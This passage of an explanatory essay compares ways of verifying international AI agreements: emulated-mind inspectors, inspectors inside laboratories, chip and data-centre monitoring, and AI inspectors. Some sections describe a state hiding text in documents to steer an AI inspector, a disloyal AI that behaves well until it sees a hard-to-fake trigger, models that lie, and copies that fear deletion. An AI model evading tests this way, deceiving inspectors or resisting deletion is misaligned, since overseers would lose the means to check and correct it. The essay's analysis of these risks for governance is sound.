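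Shulman replies that the inspectors would have consented to deletion, but that consent comes from the original or an early copy. If an inspector changes its mind about deletion during a shift, that is the kind of change reversion is meant to remove, so letting inspectors withdraw consent would mean giving up one of the scheme's safeguards.

Consent is even weaker for the copies made before the inspectors. Shulman expected most experimental changes to emulation software to leave the emulations cognitively impaired or mentally ill, and the 2012 proposal would put unstable early emulations to work under guard. Current methods of mapping a brain in enough detail also work only on dead brains, so the first volunteer would not survive the procedure in the ordinary sense.

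The political danger is larger. Dictators depend on human soldiers and officials, who may refuse an order or change sides. Shulman pointed out that a government could staff its army, police and bureaucracy with billions of copies from the same saved states and replace each one before its views had time to change. He thought these copies could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

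Shulman also thought that extending the treaty scheme to many superorganisms could produce a global singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-making body at the top. He saw this as an advantage because a singleton could end the ruthless competition that might otherwise strip emulations of human values. He acknowledged that it would also raise the risk of a world government with objectionable values, and suggested choosing and shaping the earliest emulations very carefully.

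That advice depends on whoever makes the first emulations being benevolent. If they are not, the treaty's safeguards would not protect citizens. Limiting monitors to short public messages would stop them from sending home a list of dissidents, but that rule exists to protect each government from the other, and the two governments could agree to drop it.

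## How does the idea compare with other ways of verifying AI agreements?

Emulations will probably arrive too late to check the first AI agreements, so governments would have to start with other methods. They could send human inspectors, monitor chips and data centres, or let AI systems examine each side's records.

| Inspector | What it can observe | What it may leak | Whom the parties must trust | Does it exist today? |
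|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Staff, code, logs and buildings | Anything they remember | The inspectors, and hosts who promise full access | Yes |
| Chip and data centre monitoring | How many chips a site has and how it uses them | The timing and scale of secret projects | Whoever builds and guards the devices | Partly |
| Emulated minds | Whatever a human inspector could, perhaps much faster | A few bits per report, or everything if someone steals a running copy | The examiners who test them, and the computers that run them | No |
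| AI inspectors | Any records, code or sensor data they receive | The same as emulations | The model's developers, and the computers that run it | The models do, but rivals have no settled way to trust them |

### People inside the laboratories

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) describes Whole-Lab Inspection, in which the United States and China would place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could walk around offices and data centres and question employees. They could also read messages, work logs, code and records of computer use, but not change anything. Much of this information already exists, because most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes and log their experiments.

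With that access, inspectors could enforce detailed rules. They could find the jobs that use the most computing power and check what they are for, limit how long AI agents work on their own, and measure how much a model improves in post-training, the later stage of training that refines its skills and behaviour. Because there would be far too many records to read, the proposal lets inspectors search them for possible violations with AI systems, including the company's own. Inspectors who used the company's AI would need some assurance that the company had not trained it to overlook violations.

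Whole-Lab Inspection does almost nothing to protect secrets. AI Frontiers replies that rival governments can steal most of them anyway, through spies, hacking and employees who change jobs. This is only partly convincing, because a spy might get some of a company's secrets after months of work, whereas an inspector could start reading nearly all of them on the first day. The country in the lead would also have more to lose.

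Human inspection has not always required so much access. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. But inspectors of AI would have to go inside, because a model, unlike a missile, can be sent out through a cable or used without leaving the site.

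The inspectors in Votkinsk and Utah worked for the two governments, as is normal in agreements between two states. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) counts 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements, using data from the Alva Myrdal Centre. Of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral agreements, 58 used the parties' own inspectors. In agreements among more than two states, 53% did, and the rest used international bodies.

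Shulman's joint teams follow the bilateral pattern, since each government relies on inspectors from its own lineage. He adds copies loyal to the host and would let the visitors take home only a short message.

The pattern becomes awkward with more parties. If each of 20 states insisted on its own monitor at every site, the earlier example with 100 sites would need 2,000 monitors on duty instead of 200. Andersson Sundén and colleagues favour a neutral secretariat for an agreement of that size, partly because states find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political. However, it is unclear whose brain the secretariat would copy.

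Andersson Sundén and colleagues also warn that states have tended not to demand a special inspection when the suspected violator has a powerful patron. They suggest that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically. The independent alarms in Shulman's scheme could serve the same purpose, because a monitor could report a violation without waiting for a government to accuse anyone.

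Inspectors can also monitor the people who have the relevant skills. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, treats personnel as a separate part of verification. It distinguishes between staff controls that another state can verify and claims that a state supports by giving inspectors access to its staff.

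A draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, is more specific. It would let an international agency interview researchers who had worked on banned topics and track their jobs and whereabouts. The agency could also place auditors in high-risk organisations, such as former AI companies.

This is much more practical if few people are able to develop a frontier model. A note to the treaty cites an estimate by David Luan, who led Amazon's AGI laboratory, that there are fewer than 150 people he would trust to do so with an enormous amount of computing power. Shulman and Armstrong had expected that inspectors would need to monitor scientists across whole countries. However, Luan's estimate reflects an employer's standards, and a government in a hurry might settle for less experienced researchers or use AI agents.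 Interviews also reveal only what researchers are willing to say, a weakness that reliable lie detection would fix.

### Chips and data centres

Frontier AI needs thousands of expensive chips from a few suppliers, so inspectors can compare production and sales records with the chips that each state declares. Logs and tamper-resistant devices could show how many calculations a cluster performed, and perhaps whether it was training a new model or running an old one. They cannot show what a government intends to do with the result, and a device on a declared chip cannot detect a secret site. Logs and devices also measure computing power rather than ability, and better algorithms can produce a more capable model from the same number of calculations. Daley (2026) adds in *Proving the Negative* that reasoning models can gain abilities without a new training run.

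Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would require verification devices in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides had checked and that could process secret information without revealing it.

Some of the difficulty is a matter of scale. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a ban on training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations. They would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (a type of Nvidia AI chip), worth about $500,000, outside a monitored facility. If each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, 16 of them would reach the limit on training in

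10²⁴ / (16 × 5 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about four years. But 100 such clusters, at a total cost of $50 million, could reach it together in about two weeks if they lost no efficiency by working at a distance. Harack and colleagues deliberately make the pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train large models across scattered sites with little loss. In that case, inspectors would have to account for most of the small clusters as well as the large ones.

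More monitoring can also make an agreement harder to reach. Daley considers a treaty that requires the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance. To check the declarations, a monitor might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. From the same data, it could also learn how quickly the state can mobilise computing power and which sites do national security work. Better analysis of the data would catch more violations but also reveal more secrets. A rival could also store the data until it had better tools.

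Governments that fear spying will share less, which leaves more doubt about whether they are complying. Domestic opponents of the treaty can use that doubt to demand stricter inspections, which make the fear worse. Daley's example is the 1963 negotiation over a nuclear test ban, when Washington wanted seven on-site inspections a year and Moscow offered three. Inspections would have helped to tell underground tests from earthquakes, but they were also opportunities for espionage. The treaty the two governments signed that year did not ban underground tests.

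Daley's partial remedy is "filterability", which means that monitors should be able to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to verify what they collected, kept and disclosed. Daley thinks it is unproven that this can work against a determined state. Shulman's scheme takes the idea close to its limit, because the inspectors see everything but send out so little that a rival has almost nothing to store or analyse. Shulman's scheme would not settle how much doubt a government should tolerate, which Daley considers a political decision.

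Daley and AI Frontiers disagree about how much leakage governments would accept, but each may be right about different sites. A government might let inspectors into a commercial laboratory that foreign spies had already penetrated, but it is much less likely to let them into a data centre that its own intelligence agencies use. Harack and colleagues assume that treaties may eventually have to cover even very sensitive uses of AI, and an inspector that forgets what it has seen would be most valuable for those uses.

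### An AI system in place of the emulation

That inspector might not have to be an emulation. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025), by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, considers parties who want an answer that depends on all their secrets, without revealing those secrets to each other. Traditionally, they would find an intermediary they all trust, or use cryptography to compute the answer together. Cryptography is still impractical for many complicated questions, so the researchers suggest that a capable AI model could be the intermediary. Strict rules would limit the model's inputs and outputs, control where information flows, and prevent the model from remembering the session.

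Under a treaty, both governments could examine such a model and the computer that runs it, perhaps in the jointly checked data centre that Harack and colleagues describe. Each government would then load its code, research plans and records of computer use. The model would consider one agreed question, such as whether either side has run a prohibited experiment, and could answer only "yes" or "no" for each side. The computer would then erase everything except the answers. Unlike most cryptographic methods, the model could judge whether a piece of research is dangerous, but the parties would have to trust that judgement instead of a mathematical proof.

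Shulman's later work moved in this direction. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest that a "digital mind inspector" could have full access to privately owned computers, report whether any crime was taking place, and then discard its memories. They cite Shulman's 2010 paper, but their inspector can be any kind of digital mind, and it audits private hardware. They add that its source code might be public so that everyone could check how it works. In an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2024), *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman similarly said that robot nannies, unlike human ones, can forget confidential information.

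Copying, resetting and limits on output work much the same way for any software, so the earlier calculations about leaks apply to AI inspectors too. The main difference is that AI inspectors lack a known human character. An emulation comes from a person with a history, and governments have long experience of judging whether people are loyal. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, acknowledge that humanity currently knows less about predicting and controlling advanced AI than about predicting and controlling people.

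Even so, they expect newly designed AGI to arrive before emulations, and they expect its designers to eventually have more control over its goals. Copies of one person may come into conflict because each cares about its own happiness, and most people will always want things such as survival and status. Designers might be able to build an AI without those desires, which would avoid the biggest problem with Shulman's scheme, an inspector that fears deletion.

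Deleting an AI inspector might also be less morally troubling than deleting an emulated human. Finnveden and colleagues think that frequent resets would raise severe ethical problems for human minds but could be harmless for some AI systems. Bostrom and Shulman are wary of relying on an AI's consent, especially if its designers engineered it. They also suggest saving copies of some early AIs so that people can compensate them later. An inspector's saved copy would have to predate the inspection, because a later one would contain the host's secrets.

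The inspected state writes most of the documents that an AI inspector reads, and it could hide text in them that steers the model towards a favourable verdict. A human inspector would be less vulnerable to this. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was still relatively easy to craft inputs that made leading models produce output their developers had tried to prevent. A state could practise on its own copy of the inspector, as it could on a stolen emulation. Giving both governments the model to examine is meant to build trust, but it would make such practice easier.

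### Building an inspector that both rivals accept

Bostrom and Shulman also discuss "treaty bots", AI systems that would enforce an agreement. Two rivals could build one together and make it transparent to both, but this fails if one side can plant a flaw that the other cannot detect. They could instead let the less advanced side design the bot and the more advanced side inspect it. The less advanced side would then have to be able to build a good enough bot, which for many purposes would mean AI at human level or above.

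Governments could also adapt Shulman's idea of joint teams by each sending its own AI, so that each has to trust only the one it sent. But the government with weaker AI would also have the weaker inspector, and its rival might know how to fool that inspector. This would be less of a problem with emulations, because two carefully chosen human minds are likely to be closer in ability than two AI systems whose developers are a year or two apart.

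Finnveden and colleagues take enforcement much further, suggesting that parties with different values could design AI systems that embody a compromise and give those systems enough military power to enforce it. This would address a basic problem with treaties: a state may promise restraint now and change its mind when it becomes stronger. But it would also make mistakes very hard to correct. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an AI-based institution with enough power could pursue its original goals for millions of years.

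### Can anyone test an AI inspector's honesty?

In the second part of his 80,000 Hours interview, published in July 2024, Shulman hoped that future AI systems could be more transparent than humans, so that people could verify to one another that a system works in a particular way. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody could say with certainty why a model made a particular choice or how it would act in situations unlike its training. They also wrote that leading models sometimes lied to users despite their developers' best efforts.

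Finnveden and colleagues would begin by simulating important situations and watching how the AI behaves. If the testers are at least as capable as the AI, they should notice any flaw that would reveal the test, but they cannot fake everything. For example, it can be practically impossible to recover two very large prime numbers from their product, even though multiplying them is easy. A disloyal AI could therefore behave well until someone showed it the factors of a particular huge number, which its testers had no way to find. The secret designs in a foreign laboratory could be the same kind of signal for an inspector.

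In 2023, Shulman told Patel about a possible remedy in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. Researchers would find out how a model internally represents evidence that a situation is real. They would then alter its internal activity so that it believed it had seen this evidence, and watch whether it misbehaved. The same experiment might be possible with emulations, but it would mean deliberately giving false beliefs to something much like a person.

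Shulman also hoped for "neural lie detectors", which would look for signs of dishonesty in a model's internal activity. He mentioned early work by Collin Burns, who had identified features of a neural network that correlated with whether something was true or false. Patel asked whether a model punished for every lie the detector caught would learn to lie better. Shulman suggested testing this. Researchers could train a model to claim that the sky is green while a detector monitors it, and continue until the model either fooled the detector or repeatedly failed to. If it succeeded, governments would at least know not to rely on that detector.

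Reading a whole model this way could take a great deal of work. Finnveden and colleagues supposed, using numbers they admitted were made up, that a human-level AI would take 50 days to understand 50,000 of a model's parameters. At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters would take a billion days, so a million copies of the AI would need nearly three years. They thought that an institution willing to do that much work, and to choose its systems partly for being easy to understand, would more likely than not achieve a high degree of transparency eventually. A government worried about a rival six months behind might not wait that long.

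Honesty tests could also help before governments reach an agreement. Shulman told Patel that if researchers could show that a model was planning to seize power, governments would have a stronger reason to cooperate. Each would also find it easier to believe that the others wanted to prevent a takeover.

Patel also asked whether AI could help states verify each other's intentions. Shulman thought it could in several ways, but not in the scenario they were discussing, where hostile AIs had already subverted every system people relied on. Joint inspection is vulnerable to a milder version of this problem. If two governments trained their inspectors by similar methods, both might have the same hidden fault, and their agreement would then be worth little more than one inspector's verdict. Human inspectors are slower and remember what they see, but they would be unlikely to share that fault.
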